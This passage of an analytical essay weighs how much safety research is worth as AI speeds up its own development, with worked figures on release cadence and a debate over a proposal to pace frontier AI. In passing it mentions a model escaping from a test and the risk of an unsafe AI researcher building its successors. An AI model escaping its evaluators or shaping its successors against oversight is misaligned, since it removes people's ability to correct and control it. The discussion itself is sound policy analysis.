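The tenfold loss is much larger than the fifth that Ord took off the value of a book, but the two figures answer different questions. Charbel-Raphaël assumed that timelines really are short, while Ord allowed for only a one-in-five chance of that. If long-term research keeps its full value when timelines are long and a tenth of it when they are short, Ord's odds give

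0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of the full value. If the chance of short timelines is 80%, the research keeps 28%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the forecast.

Other commenters questioned whether outsiders would be able to use AI for such research. Lucas Teixeira expected AI companies to keep more of their computing power for their own work. Thane Ruthenis thought that they might stop selling access to their best models, and that a 90-day lead could become enormous if progress accelerated.

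Recent evidence partly supports these concerns. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when METR published its assessment, Anthropic hadn't released three models it had finished training between July and October 2026. Outside researchers therefore work with weaker models than Anthropic's staff. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing no general change in pace. But METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, so people were still choosing the direction of the work.

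Some unfinished research is valuable because nobody can do it faster later. A commenter called avturchin gave the example of ageing research, which depends on following people for many years. An AI system could analyse the resulting records quickly, but it couldn't go back and collect them. The same applies to records of how several years of chatbot use affect pupils.

### More releases and less time between them

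If AI speeds up AI research, developers may release models more often, which would create more decisions. But people would have less time to study each model and decide what to do about it.

Suppose the power to revise ends in a year, and a developer needs seven months to receive a finding about its current model and act on it. If the finding applies to one release, it again has an 80% chance of applying to the next. The last column adds up the chances that the finding applies to each release, so 1.0 means the finding is worth as much as one certain to apply to a single release.

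| Time between releases | Releases in the time left | Releases the finding reaches | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 months | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 months, with the study and response twice as fast | 8 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 months, with only six months left | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the number of releases hardly changes the value of the finding, because the finding reaches twice as many models but is less likely to apply to each. If AI also helps people study models and respond twice as fast, the value doubles. The value falls to zero if faster progress ends the power to revise after six months, before anyone can use the finding.

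The second row also assumes that a busy developer is as likely to act on the finding as one with three months between releases. If the shorter interval halved that chance, the finding would be worth only 0.5. So the objection is right if people can't keep up, even when the year contains more decisions. Researchers can reduce the problem by turning a finding into an automatic test that the developer runs on every new model, so staff don't have to study the report each time.

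AI can help people write and run such a test, but if a harm takes two years to appear, AI can't make it appear in two months. AI also may not speed up legislatures much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

Speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up a whole organisation by the same amount. In October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence. But a similar gap could easily appear in safety work, since a researcher who writes reports much faster still needs someone to read and act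 on them.

### Buying an extra year or two

Another response is to delay the end of the series of decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make the models safer.

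He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

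Extra time would make the finding more valuable whether the developer used it to release more models or to space the same number further apart. In the first row of the last table, the developer has one year and the finding is worth 0.9. If the developer has two years and still releases a model every three months, the finding reaches six releases and is worth 1.9. If it instead spreads its four releases over the two years, the finding reaches three of them and is worth 1.6. A slowdown can therefore make late research more useful without adding any releases, because people have more time to act between them.

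A legislature that amends its law every three years would gain less. One extra year adds about a one-in-three chance of another amendment, and two extra years add a two-in-three chance.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman backed the proposal and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk supported it too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would protect the public from some misuse. It would protect less against a model being stolen or escaping from a test, and outsiders would learn less from public use.

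Others objected to letting the companies set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to pause, partly because of competition, and a voluntary agreement to slow down would face the same pressure.

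Governments had different objections. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei did want to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, and he supported restricting China's access to advanced chips.

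Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, thought the proposal didn't go far enough. They preferred an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies weren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

The proposal had not visibly slowed Anthropic by October, the month of METR's estimate, but a few weeks is too short to judge it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic. A law could bind companies that would ignore a voluntary agreement. But if the shortest forecasts are right, a legislature may have only one chance to pass such a law, and it would have to act before it had much of the evidence that the extra time is meant to provide.
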